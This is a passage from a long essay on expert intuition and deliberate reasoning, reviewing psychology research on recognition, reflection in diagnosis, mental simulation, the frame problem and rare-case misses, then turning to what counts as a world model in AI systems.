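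Falchi has applied the same two conditions to neural networks, with a representative training set in place of long practice. The conditions fit networks well, and they reveal a weakness that networks share with human experts. A rare case may have valid cues, but neither the doctor nor the network has had much chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The physics is still regular, but the firefighters have never seen this happen. Kahneman and Klein count chess, which supplied much of the evidence for recognition, among the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge.

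Intuition feels the same whether or not it has experience behind it. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain after learning this. He later called this the illusion of validity. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein think that confidence often reflects how well the pieces of information fit together, so a little weak evidence can make people very confident if it all points the same way.

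They do credit experts with a related ability that works better. An experienced physician can often notice that a case fits no familiar category and that she needs to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Her experience has equipped her to detect this mismatch in the patient. But if the patient's symptoms resemble those of a common illness he does not have, there is no mismatch to notice, and the wrong diagnosis may come to mind as quickly as the right one would.

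## When experts stop and reason

Experts don't always act on the first judgement that comes to mind. According to premise 2, they can stop, build a model of the situation and reason with it. Psychologists have learned a good deal about what this reasoning involves and how much it helps, but they know less about what makes an expert start doing it.

### What reasoning adds to recognition

Most adults know at once that 2 + 2 is 4, but have to work out 17 × 24. They might notice that 10 × 24 is 240, remember that, find that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. A forum essay, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, uses this example to argue that slow reasoning consists largely of fast steps. Finding 10 × 24 is almost automatic. The hard part is remembering the original problem and the partial results while doing the next step. People do this in working memory, which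 holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while they use it. If the essay is right, analytic reasoning is largely a series of acts of recognition, linked by working memory.

Reasoning also lets people think about things they don't believe. Someone looking at an apple in a tree can imagine knocking it down with a stone and watching it fall, while still believing that the real apple is in the tree. The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls this cognitive decoupling. The person works on a mental copy of the apple and leaves the original belief unchanged. The doctor in the invented case did the same when she supposed that her patient's haemoglobin was at fault and asked what the instruments would then show.

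Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, use these two features to define Type 2 processing. It requires working memory, and it involves reasoning about what is supposed rather than believed. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and needs little or no working memory. It includes inborn responses and skills practised until they are automatic, so it also includes expert recognition. In their theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may or may not change. A fire commander who imagines carrying out the first plan that occurred to him is using Type 2 processing to check a Type 1 answer.

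Some of the evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people judged whether a conclusion had to follow from two statements. In one argument, the statements were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71% of people accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form with the conclusion that some millionaires are not rich.

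Later experimenters gave people less time, or made them hold something else in memory while they judged. People then reasoned less logically and relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and both logic and belief should have influenced their answers less.

### The objection to two types

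Popular accounts give the two types many more features, describing one as fast, unconscious and prone to error and the other as slow, conscious and correct. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that nobody has shown that such features cluster into two groups. They focus on whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor her fingers, but she never starts typing without intending to. Another example is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. The wrong answer comes to mind only because people are trying to solve the puzzle, but they can't prevent it, so the process is intentional but not controlled.

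Five psychologists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that the 2013 paper had already rejected the long list of features, and argued that a theory of two types needs only one feature to distinguish them. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else cannot yield predictions. They also quoted passages, some written after 2013, in which the same psychologists continued to describe Type 1 processes as fast and effortless.

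The critics are right about the long list, but their second point goes too far. The definition by working memory does predict that giving people something else to remember will impair one kind of answer and spare the other. *In Search of Intuition*, by the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff, raises a different problem, which is that "autonomous" is a negative description and may cover many unrelated processes. Chudnoff adds that some intuitions take effort to reach. Most people feel sure that a line cannot pass through every point of a square. After a careful explanation of how mathematicians construct such a line, they can come to see that it does, and the insight then feels as direct as any other.

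The narrow definition is enough for premise 2. Experts do something that needs working memory and lets them reason about suppositions. This doesn't imply that the reasoning is always conscious or slow, or that it gives better answers.

### Rasmussen's three levels

Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer whose scheme Cummings extended, studied operators of industrial plants, who spend long periods on routine work and occasionally face something new. He distinguished three levels of performance. In a 1983 paper, he showed how an operator could work at all three levels while using a single instrument, a meter for the flow of liquid through a pipe.

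1. At the skill-based level, the operator wants a certain rate of flow. He watches the needle and turns the valve to keep it on the mark, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane. He makes the small corrections without thinking about them.
2. At the rule-based level, he has shut the valve, and the needle should be at zero. It is a little above. He knows this situation and has a rule for it, which is to recalibrate the meter.
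3. At the knowledge-based level, he has recalibrated the meter and the needle still shows a flow. He has no rule for this. He has to think about what the meter measures and how the pipes connect, and ask what could make liquid move when the valve is shut. Perhaps there is a leak.

The needle may be in the same position the second and third time, but the operator first takes it as a cue for a familiar action and later uses a mental model to interpret it as evidence about the pipes. The first two levels are forms of recognition, and only the third requires the kind of reasoning in premise 2.

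An operator who has dealt with three such leaks may have a rule for the next one, so the level depends on the person as well as the problem. Assigning situations to levels in advance is therefore risky. Cummings gives a stop sign half hidden by leaves as an example of knowledge-based reasoning, but an experienced driver has seen many overgrown signs and may simply recognise another.

### How much extra thought helps in chess

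A chess player's first idea is usually good enough to play, but he may find a better move by thinking longer. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, using problems that each had a clear best move. They used a strong chess program to score the move each player favoured at the start and the one he finally chose. Final choices were better than first ones for both experts and less skilled players, on both easy and difficult problems.

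eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) presented the result as a correction to Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Blink*, which suggested that people would sometimes do better to trust their intuition. It is a fair correction for positions of this kind. But these were tactical problems, in which a player wins or loses by an exact sequence of moves, and calculation should help most there. In addition, the move a player favours first is not quite the move he would have played if he had been forced to choose at once.

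*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, where the aim is a long-term advantage. Players at three skill levels made a quick choice, named other candidate moves and then chose the best. The weaker players had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially when short of time.

Researchers who compare whole games at different speeds have reached conflicting conclusions. Burns found a close match between speed chess and standard ratings, which suggests that slow thinking contributes little to the differences between players. Gobet and Simon came to a similar view in 1996 after studying games in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played teams of four to eight strong players simultaneously. He had only a fraction of the usual time for each move, but he played only about 100 rating points below his normal level.

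Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disagreed. In 2003 they used a chess program to count serious mistakes by 23 grandmasters in both slow games and rapid games, which allow each player roughly half an hour. The grandmasters made about 5.0 serious mistakes per thousand moves in slow games and 6.9 in rapid ones, an increase of more than a third. Gobet replied that the results were not clear-cut and could also support the importance of pattern recognition. His reading is plausible, because even in rapid games the grandmasters avoided serious mistakes on more than 99% of their moves.

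Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A correlation between fast and slow chess shows whether the same players do best at both. If less time made every player worse by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, even though thinking time mattered a great deal to the quality of the moves. Counting mistakes measures that quality directly. But Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues found in 2007 that time affects the ranking too. In online games, the difference between two players' ratings predicted the winner less well as the time limit got shorter. So strong players' advantage seems to come from slow thinking as well as from better first ideas.

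*When should I trust my gut* (2012) reports two laboratory studies of tasks that people cannot easily break into parts, one on basketball and the other on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Intuition did better, relative to analysis, among people who knew the subject well than among those who did not. By contrast, a chess player can break a tactic into parts by examining one reply at a time.

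### Deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis

Doctors have tested whether a second, slower look at a case improves their diagnoses. Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing. She does the same for alternative diagnoses and then ranks them.

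In a trial the group published in 2008, 42 junior hospital doctors in Brazil diagnosed 16 written cases, some by first impression and some by reflection. Reflection improved their accuracy on complex, unusual cases but made no difference on routine ones. Premise 3 predicts this pattern, although doctors working from written cases don't have to decide which questions to ask or which tests to order.

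A second trial, published in 2010, looked at one way recognition can fail. It involved 36 junior doctors in the Netherlands, half in their first year of specialist training and half in their second. They first assessed a set of cases, then quickly diagnosed new ones, some of which looked like the earlier cases but had a different cause. The second-year doctors did worse on these lookalikes than on other cases, apparently because the earlier diagnosis came to mind too easily. The first-year doctors did not show this effect. Accuracy improved when the doctors went back to the cases and reflected on them.

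However, simply telling doctors to think harder may achieve nothing. In a trial published in 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues gave 20 written cases to 204 junior doctors in Canada. They told one group to work as fast as possible and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case. Both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right.

The instructions may explain the difference. Mamede's doctors had to look for evidence against their first idea, while Norman's could spend the extra seconds going over it again. Norman's group concludes that most diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge, which a doctor cannot supply by reflecting. The two explanations are compatible, since reflection can help a doctor who knows the disease but did not think of it, and can do little for one who has never heard of it.

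In all these trials, the experimenter told the doctors when to reflect, but on a ward they have to decide for themselves. If reflection helps mainly on complex cases, a doctor without time to reflect on every patient needs a way to tell which cases are complex.

### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how a person, an animal or a program can learn from reward, offers a more exact account of how the brain might make this choice. It describes two ways to choose an action.

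Model-free control uses stored values. Each action in each situation has a single number, Q, which estimates how much reward the action brings. After each attempt, the learner adjusts the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Here r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. When the reward comes only after several actions, r also includes the stored value of the next situation. The learner takes the action with the highest estimate. This is fast, but the estimate contains no information about what the reward is or why the action leads to it.

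Model-based control uses a model of what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. When a choice arises, the learner works forward through the model and adds up those values. This planning takes time and memory.

Suppose a rat has learned a simple maze. Turning left leads to cheese, worth 10 points to the rat, and turning right leads to grain, worth 6. After many trips, the stored values are 10 for left and 6 for right. A planner's model contains four facts: which food each turn leads to and how much each food is worth. Both methods lead the rat to turn left.

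Now the rat eats some cheese in its home cage and falls ill, so the value of cheese in its model drops to 0. Back in the maze, a rat that plans with this model works out that left leads to cheese and turns right. A rat that relies on stored values turns left, because it has not turned left since it fell ill, so its stored value for left is still 10.

With a learning rate of 0.2, a visit that brings no reward reduces the stored value by a fifth. The value for left falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, then to 5.12. The rat makes three unrewarded trips before the value for left drops below the 6 points stored for right.

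In 1982 Christopher Adams ran this test with real rats. He trained them to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unattractive by pairing it with illness. He tested them without giving any sugar, so they could not learn from new rewards. Rats that had earned 100 rewards in training pressed less than before, while those that had earned 500 kept pressing much as if nothing had changed. With more practice, the rats seem to have moved from planning to habit.

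In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested that the brain uses both planning and stored values, estimates how uncertain each one is, and lets the more certain one decide. Planning makes better use of a few experiences, because a single new fact can change the value of every action that depends on it. Stored values need many experiences before they are accurate. But each step of planning ahead adds a little inaccuracy that practice does not remove.

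An example with invented numbers shows how control would pass from planning to habit. Suppose planning is typically off by 1 point, however long the rat has trained, and the stored value is typically off by 4/√n points after n trips. After 4 trips, the stored value is off by 2 points, so planning takes control. After 16 trips, the two errors are equal. After 100 trips, the stored value is off by only 0.4 points, so habit takes control.

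Studies of brain damage fit the idea that there are two systems. When experimenters damaged one part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, the rat still responded to the change in the food's value even after long training. When they damaged part of the prefrontal cortex, the rat instead acted from habit after only a little training. In people, Sang Wan Lee and colleagues found in 2014 that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how reliable each system's predictions had recently been, which is consistent with the proposal.

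The effect of long practice has been harder to reproduce in people than in rats. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to make people insensitive to changes in a reward's value. An hour or so of pressing buttons in a laboratory may be too little to form a strong habit, but given these failures, it is uncertain how far the results from rats apply to people.

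Expert recognition also includes more than a stored value. It comes with expectations, and the expert can notice when they fail, as the commander at the apartment fire did. The value stored for a left turn doesn't include any expectation about cheese.

### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

The proposal by Daw and his colleagues implies that habit keeps control when it is least reliable, in experts as well as rats. After 100 trips, the rat's stored value for turning left is wrong by an estimated 0.4 points. If the cheese then becomes worthless, the value is wrong by 10 points, but the estimated error is still 0.4 because it comes from past trips and the rat hasn't made a new one.

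De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, finds a related difficulty in most theories that divide thinking into intuition and deliberation. In one of his examples, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from either a small tray with 1 red marble among 10 or a large tray with 9 among 100. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9% chance of winning and the small tray gives them 10%. The traditional explanation is that people intuitively favor the large tray and can reach the right answer only by deliberating. But then they have no reason to start deliberating. They would notice a conflict only if they already had the right answer, which the explanation assumes they can't get without deliberating.

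De Neys's proposed solution is that fast thinking can produce both answers. When two quick answers come to mind with similar strength, people feel unsure and deliberate. This account fits experienced people, who have often practised the correct response until it is fast as well. In a 2012 passage quoted in the forum essay, Evans compares Type 2 thinking to a temporary committee formed to deal with one problem, and says that "some rapid and preconscious process" must assemble it. On both accounts, fast processing decides whether slow reasoning starts.

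People seem to decide whether to rethink a first answer by how right it feels. Evans and Stanovich report that people who are confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it and are less likely to change it. This happens even in tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Some people are also more inclined than others to check their intuitions, however confident they feel.

An expert who can reason from a good model may therefore fail to do so when it is needed. Rasmussen's operator began to think about the pipes because the needle stayed above zero after he recalibrated the meter. If the meter had been stuck at zero, he would have shut the valve, seen the reading he expected and moved on to his next task while the pipe kept leaking.

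## Building a mental model for a new situation

An expert who has noticed that a case is strange still has to work out what is going on. According to premise 2, she can build a model of the case and reason with it, and according to premise 3, this is how experts cope with rare and out-of-distribution cases. Most experiments on model-building used ordinary people and small puzzles. They can show whether and how people build such models, but they are weaker evidence of how well experts do it at work.

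### Craik and Johnson-Laird

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads. He compared it to a machine that Lord Kelvin designed to predict tides. The machine's pulleys add up several regular movements, much as the pulls of the moon and sun add up to move the water, even though the machine looks nothing like the sea. In Craik's account, a person translates a situation into internal symbols, works on the symbols to produce new ones, and translates the result back into an expectation or an action. This lets her learn that an action is dangerous without performing it.

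In the 1980s Philip Johnson-Laird turned the idea into a testable theory of reasoning. He proposed that when people hear a description, they build a model of an arrangement that fits it, draw a conclusion from the model, and then look for another arrangement that fits the description but contradicts the conclusion.

Suppose that a knife is to the right of a plate and a spoon is to the left of the plate. A cup is in front of the spoon and a jug is in front of the plate. Only one arrangement fits, and in it the cup is to the left of the jug. If the knife is instead to the left of the plate, the knife and spoon could be in either order, so two arrangements fit. The cup is still to the left of the jug in both, but a reasoner has to check both to be sure. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested problems of this sort in 1989 and found that people made more mistakes when two arrangements were possible,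 even though the answer was the same. We would expect this if people build models and hold them in working memory.

### Simulating a falling tower

Craik's idea became much more precise when psychologists could borrow software from video games. A game's physics engine stores the position, shape and weight of each object and uses simplified laws of motion to calculate how the objects move in each tiny step of time. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have something similar in their heads and run it several times to predict what will happen.

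Each run starts from a slightly different scene, because an observer can't be sure exactly where every object is. In the version that best matched people's judgements of block towers, a block's position typically varied by a fifth of the length of its shorter side, and each run could include a disturbance about as strong as a light tap. The prediction is the average share of blocks that fall. For example, if a tower has 10 blocks and 9, 10, 0 and 7 of them fall in four runs, the average is 65%, and the tower looks fairly likely to collapse.

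Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. The noisy simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation, which started from the blocks' true positions and added no disturbance. One delicately balanced tower shows why the exact simulation matched people less well. The tower would have stood, but almost any small shift would have brought it down. The noisy simulation predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people rated it among the least stable towers in the set.

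The participants saw what really happened after each judgement, so they might have learned during the experiment which shapes fall. But ten other people who got no feedback gave nearly the same average ratings.

The best evidence for a model is that the same simulation could predict people's answers to different questions. When people had to say which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the simulation's for 89% of the towers, with no change to its settings. A stored impression that tall, crooked towers are unstable doesn't include a direction of fall. In another experiment, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. A simulation that included the difference in weight correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings, compared with 0.63 for one that didn't. Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the judgements without a simulation, from features such as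 the tower's height. This worked less well, and they had to choose a new combination of features for each experiment.

Other psychologists think that people use rules. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes a long-standing theory that people who have seen a half-supported cup fall from a table will expect a half-supported plate to fall too. Rules this specific would have trouble covering all of Battaglia's questions, but more general rules might manage it. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a special mental capacity for physical prediction, but leaves open whether it works by simulation or by such general rules. The difference is not crucial for premise 2, because general rules about how objects affect one another would also be a mental model.

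However, people judge simple physical scenes at a glance. If Battaglia and colleagues are right, people can make a fast judgement by running a mental model, so speed alone doesn't show that they relied on recognition. In the numbered argument, experts try recognition first and build a model when that fails, but with simple physical scenes people may do both at once.

### Planning with part of the maze

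A tower has ten blocks, but a kitchen or a hospital ward contains far more objects than anyone can hold in working memory. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people leave most of them out. They proposed a formula for how much a simplified version of a problem is worth:

V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

In a maze, c is the set of obstacles a person keeps in mind, and |c| is the number of obstacles in it. The plan π_c would be the best route if those were the only obstacles. U(π_c) measures how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point.

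Suppose a maze has seven obstacles. One blocks the direct route, a second blocks the shortest way round the first, and the other five are out of the way. Someone who ignores all seven will plan to walk straight through the first and get stuck. Someone who keeps only the first in mind will get stuck at the second. Someone who keeps both in mind will find a route of 14 steps, and the value is −14 − 2 = −16. Keeping all seven in mind leads to the same route but lowers the value to −14 − 7 = −21. The best simplification therefore contains only the two obstacles that affect the route.

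Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes like this and then say how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the formula, they should keep in mind. In a stricter test, 78 people had to recall where an obstacle had been. Some obstacles in these mazes were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it, and the formula predicted which ones people would remember. Other people looked at the same patterns without planning, or followed a trail of crumbs through the maze, but their memories did not explain the result.

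The formula can't describe how people find a good simplification. To know whether her simplification was good, a person would have to test a plan against the whole maze, which takes more work than planning with the whole maze from the start. Ho and colleagues had a computer try every possible set of obstacles, and they say this is not a theory of the mental process.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people build a mental model as they use it, so they never have to compare possible simplifications. People start with almost nothing in the model. They imagine the first step, look at the scene just ahead of the imagined movement, and add an obstacle only if the movement is about to run into it. Then they imagine the next step, and gradually forget obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

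The two accounts make similar predictions for most mazes. To separate them, Chen and colleagues showed people a ball above a board of obstacles and asked which of five sections of the floor it would land in. The ball would hit some obstacles that didn't affect which section it landed in. The formula by Ho and colleagues gives these obstacles no value and predicts that people will forget them, but people remembered them well. They were worse at remembering some obstacles that greatly affected where the ball landed but that it would hit only about half the time. What people remembered had a correlation of 0.84 with the new account's predictions and −0.65 with the formula's.

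Building a model this way saves effort, but it leaves out anything the imagined events don't involve. Klein's lieutenant, for example, may have overlooked the size of the ladder belt because nothing in the rescue he imagined drew his attention to it.

### The frame problem

All the information needed to solve a maze is on the screen, but the doctor with the grey-faced patient had to remember the spray a colleague had used an hour earlier. She also knew thousands of other things about the patient, the hospital and the human body, nearly all of them irrelevant.

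Choosing the relevant facts is one form of the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in 1969 while trying to describe actions to a computer in formal logic. They also had to state everything an action does not change, for example that moving a block leaves its colour the same. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how anyone decides what is relevant without first considering everything.

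Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader question in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how the wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room dismissing thousands of irrelevant consequences one by one until the bomb destroys its battery too.

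Nobody can reason over everything, because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly. Thirty facts that could each be true or false can combine in about a billion ways, and three hundred in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for many problems, but no known method solves every case efficiently.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people divide the task in two. They first pick out a small part of what they know, using learned associations, and build a model from it. Then they reason carefully inside that model and ignore everything else. In symbols,

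P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M).

A is the answer, τ is the task and K is everything the person knows. K′ is the small part of K that she calls to mind, and M is the model she builds from it. An ideal reasoner would compute the probability on the left, but that takes far too long. The probability on the right is manageable to compute, and it is close to the left one if K′ includes what matters for the task.

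### A model of a tug-of-war

To test the idea, Wong and colleagues built a system that carries out both parts, called a Model Synthesis Architecture. A language model picks out the relevant knowledge and writes the model as a short program. Ordinary software then runs that program to get the answers. The following steps use one of their examples, in which Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle.

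1. Parsing. The language model translates each reported event and each question into a line of code. One line states that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, though nothing yet defines what that does.
2. Background knowledge. The language model writes down in English what else matters. For example, athletes differ in strength, they make different amounts of effort in each match, and an injury weakens someone in later matches.
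3. Dependencies. For each such description it lists which quantities depend on which. It produces eight descriptions with their lists, scores them, and keeps the best.
4. The program. It turns the chosen description into code that can produce random imaginary tournaments. In this example, an earlier shoulder injury multiplies an athlete's pull by 0.7.
5. Inference. The software runs the program many times, discards every tournament whose results differ from the reported ones, and reads the answers off the rest.

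If Kay's strength is 60 in one imaginary tournament and she makes 90% effort in every match, her pull is 60 × 0.9 = 54 in the first match and 60 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 37.8 after the injury. The software can predict the next match without a special rule because the injury now affects every later result that depends on Kay's pull.

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on the Model Olympics, their set of short stories about sports tournaments. Each story gave some results and was followed by eight questions about how strong certain athletes were, how they had performed in a particular match, and who would win a new one. People answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, and they could spread out their clicks if they were unsure.

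In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that explained in detail how strength and effort determine the result. In the second, 80 people read stories that named the relevant factors, but they had to work out for themselves how those factors interact. For the third, 20 people invented new details, such as an energy drink or a rower's inexperience, that would change their predictions. Another 20 people then judged nine stories containing these details. The researchers could not write a complete model for the third experiment in advance because they did not know which details people would invent.

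In all three experiments, the system's answers matched people's about as closely as the answers from one half of the participants matched those from the other half. Wong and colleagues also gave the same stories to the language model alone. Whether it answered directly or wrote out a chain of thought first, its answers were generally less like people's than the full system's were. The difference was greatest with the invented details. For biathlon, which the participants said they did not know well, the language model alone matched people about as well as the full system did.

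The language model seemed to give too much weight to surprises. If a fast runner lost once to a slow one, it sometimes rated the slow runner as faster despite the earlier results. People and the full system treated the loss as probably a fluke. This makes sense for a system with an explicit model, in which a strong athlete can have one bad day, but Wong and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

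The experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 Meta model that is not a reasoning model, so they support a narrower conclusion about AI than the title might suggest. Wong and colleagues expect that leading reasoning models would answer better on their own and also write better programs, so we can't infer how large the gap would be today. Newer work gives the paper some indirect support. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared reasoning models with people on 210 likelihood judgements and found that the models did not reproduce the pattern or the variety of people's answers. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports that a combination of language and code matched people on several kinds of inductive problem, while language models alone did not. But all these comparisons measure resemblance to people, and an answer can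 differ from a typical person's and still be correct.

The system also had help with some of the model-building. Its language model saw worked examples from other sports, and it couldn't handle injuries that matter only in later matches until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about time. The researchers used nine of the 81 details that people invented, all about a single athlete, and left out details about the world in general, such as rain. So the system dealt with new combinations of mostly familiar parts, and it struggled when it lacked a part it needed.

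The results show that small models built for the occasion can reproduce people's judgements, including on stories with unplanned details. They don't show that people go through these five steps, but they are still some of the most direct support for premise 2. The system is also an example of an AI that builds a model on demand, which it does by writing a program.

### When the model in the head is wrong

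People can have a model of a situation and still get simple things wrong. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and two colleagues showed students drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of the end. The ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many students, including some who had taken physics, drew a path that kept curving.

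Later researchers have judged human intuition less harshly. Battaglia and colleagues note that most people in the early studies usually got the answer right, and that people are often accurate when they see or handle moving objects. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* cites work that attributes the mistakes partly to how experimenters asked the questions. But in a 1986 follow-up, Mary Kaiser and two colleagues found that students did better when the problem was about water leaving a curved hose, and that solving the hose problem first did not help them with the ball and tube. The students seem to have solved the hose problem by remembering what water does, without having a model of motion that covered both cases.

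People's judgements also sometimes conflict with the theory that they predict events by counting the results of simulations. Every simulation in which a ball hits a wall *and* rolls into a hole is also one in which it rolls into the hole, so the combination can't come up more often than the second event alone. Yet in a 2020 study by Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, people who watched videos of physical scenes rated such combinations as more likely than one of the events by itself. Something other than counting simulations must have influenced these judgements. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, whose simulations match many human judgements, raises the possibility that people turn to cruder, qualitative reasoning when simulation is too demanding.

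People's models are often shallower than they think. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain, step by step, how each device works. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when they asked about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking a dish. Someone who can use a lock and knows roughly that the key moves something inside may feel that she understands it until she needs to repair it.

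Specialists presumably have deeper models of the things they work on. But no one specializes in everything that can go wrong, and an unusual case may depend on a part of the system that the expert has never had to explain.

### Missing what is unexpected or rare

An expert can't build a model of something she hasn't noticed. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, the small lumps that can be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. When the experimenters later showed them the image and asked whether they saw anything unusual, all of them could see the gorilla.

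The radiologists missed the gorilla in the lung image because they were looking for small white lumps. Few images could be further outside a radiologist's experience, and seeing that the gorilla didn't belong there takes no medical knowledge. Missing it was not quite a medical failure, since the picture was harmless and finding gorillas wasn't part of their task. But it is evidence against the idea that experts will automatically stop and think when something bizarre appears.

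People also miss things they *are* looking for if those things rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, as a baggage screener searches for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%.

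A radiologist who can recognize a cancer may still overlook it because she has seen so many healthy scans. This is partly reasonable, since demanding stronger evidence before reporting a rare disease prevents many false alarms and may reduce her total errors. But it also means she misses more of the patients who have the disease. Training a neural network to reduce its average error can likewise make it miss rare cases.

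### What remains of premises 2 and 3

People can build a small model of a new situation and use it to answer new questions, so premise 2 is true in a modest form. The model leaves out most of the situation, sometimes including the part that matters, and it is no better than the knowledge that goes into it. Most of the evidence for this comes from blocks, mazes and sports stories. The evidence on experts includes accounts like the lieutenant's and trials such as Mamede's, in which structured reflection helped doctors with complex cases.

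Premise 3 is too strong. An expert copes with an unfamiliar case by building a model only if she notices that it is unfamiliar, knows the relevant facts, thinks of them, and has enough time. If a case is merely rare, she may recognise it from years ago, or she may miss it because it is rare. A fair test of an AI system on rare cases should therefore compare it with how experts actually perform on the same cases, including their mistakes. In the mammogram study, the experts' miss rate was more than twice as high in ordinary practice as in the test session, so a comparison based on a test session could make experts look much better at finding rare cancers than they are in the clinic.

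## What it means for an AI system to have a world model

Premise 4 is that current AI systems have no equivalent of an expert's model-building. To test it, we need to know what would count as an equivalent, and AI researchers disagree about that. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they use the term "world model" for programs that predict how an environment will change, for video generators and for learned simulators. Some also use it for whatever representation of the world a language model forms while learning to predict text. Four senses of the term matter for the argument about experts.

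1. A predictor is a component that takes the present state and an action and predicts the next state. An engineer can point to it and compare its predictions with what happens.
2. A readable state is a pattern in a network's activity that shows how things stand in some domain, such as where the pieces are on a board. The evidence for it is a successful probe, a small model trained to read that information off the activity.
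3. A state in use is a readable state on which the network's outputs depend. To show this, an experimenter changes the state inside the network and checks that the outputs change to match.
4. Faithful generalisation is a tendency to extend what the network learns in the way the true structure of the domain would. To test for it, an experimenter teaches the network a new task from a few examples and sees how it treats the remaining cases.

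For LeCun, a world model is a predictor. For Sutskever, it is a compressed, usable representation, which is a state in use. Mitchell's test is whether a system does the right thing in a new situation, which comes closest to faithful generalisation. Because they define the term differently, one of them can say that language models have a world model and another can say that they don't, without contradicting each other.

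None of the four is an on-demand model, because a network acquires all of them in training and applies them to every case. But people build on-demand models from what they already know, so it matters what a network has learned that it could use to build one.

### Systems with a built-in predictor

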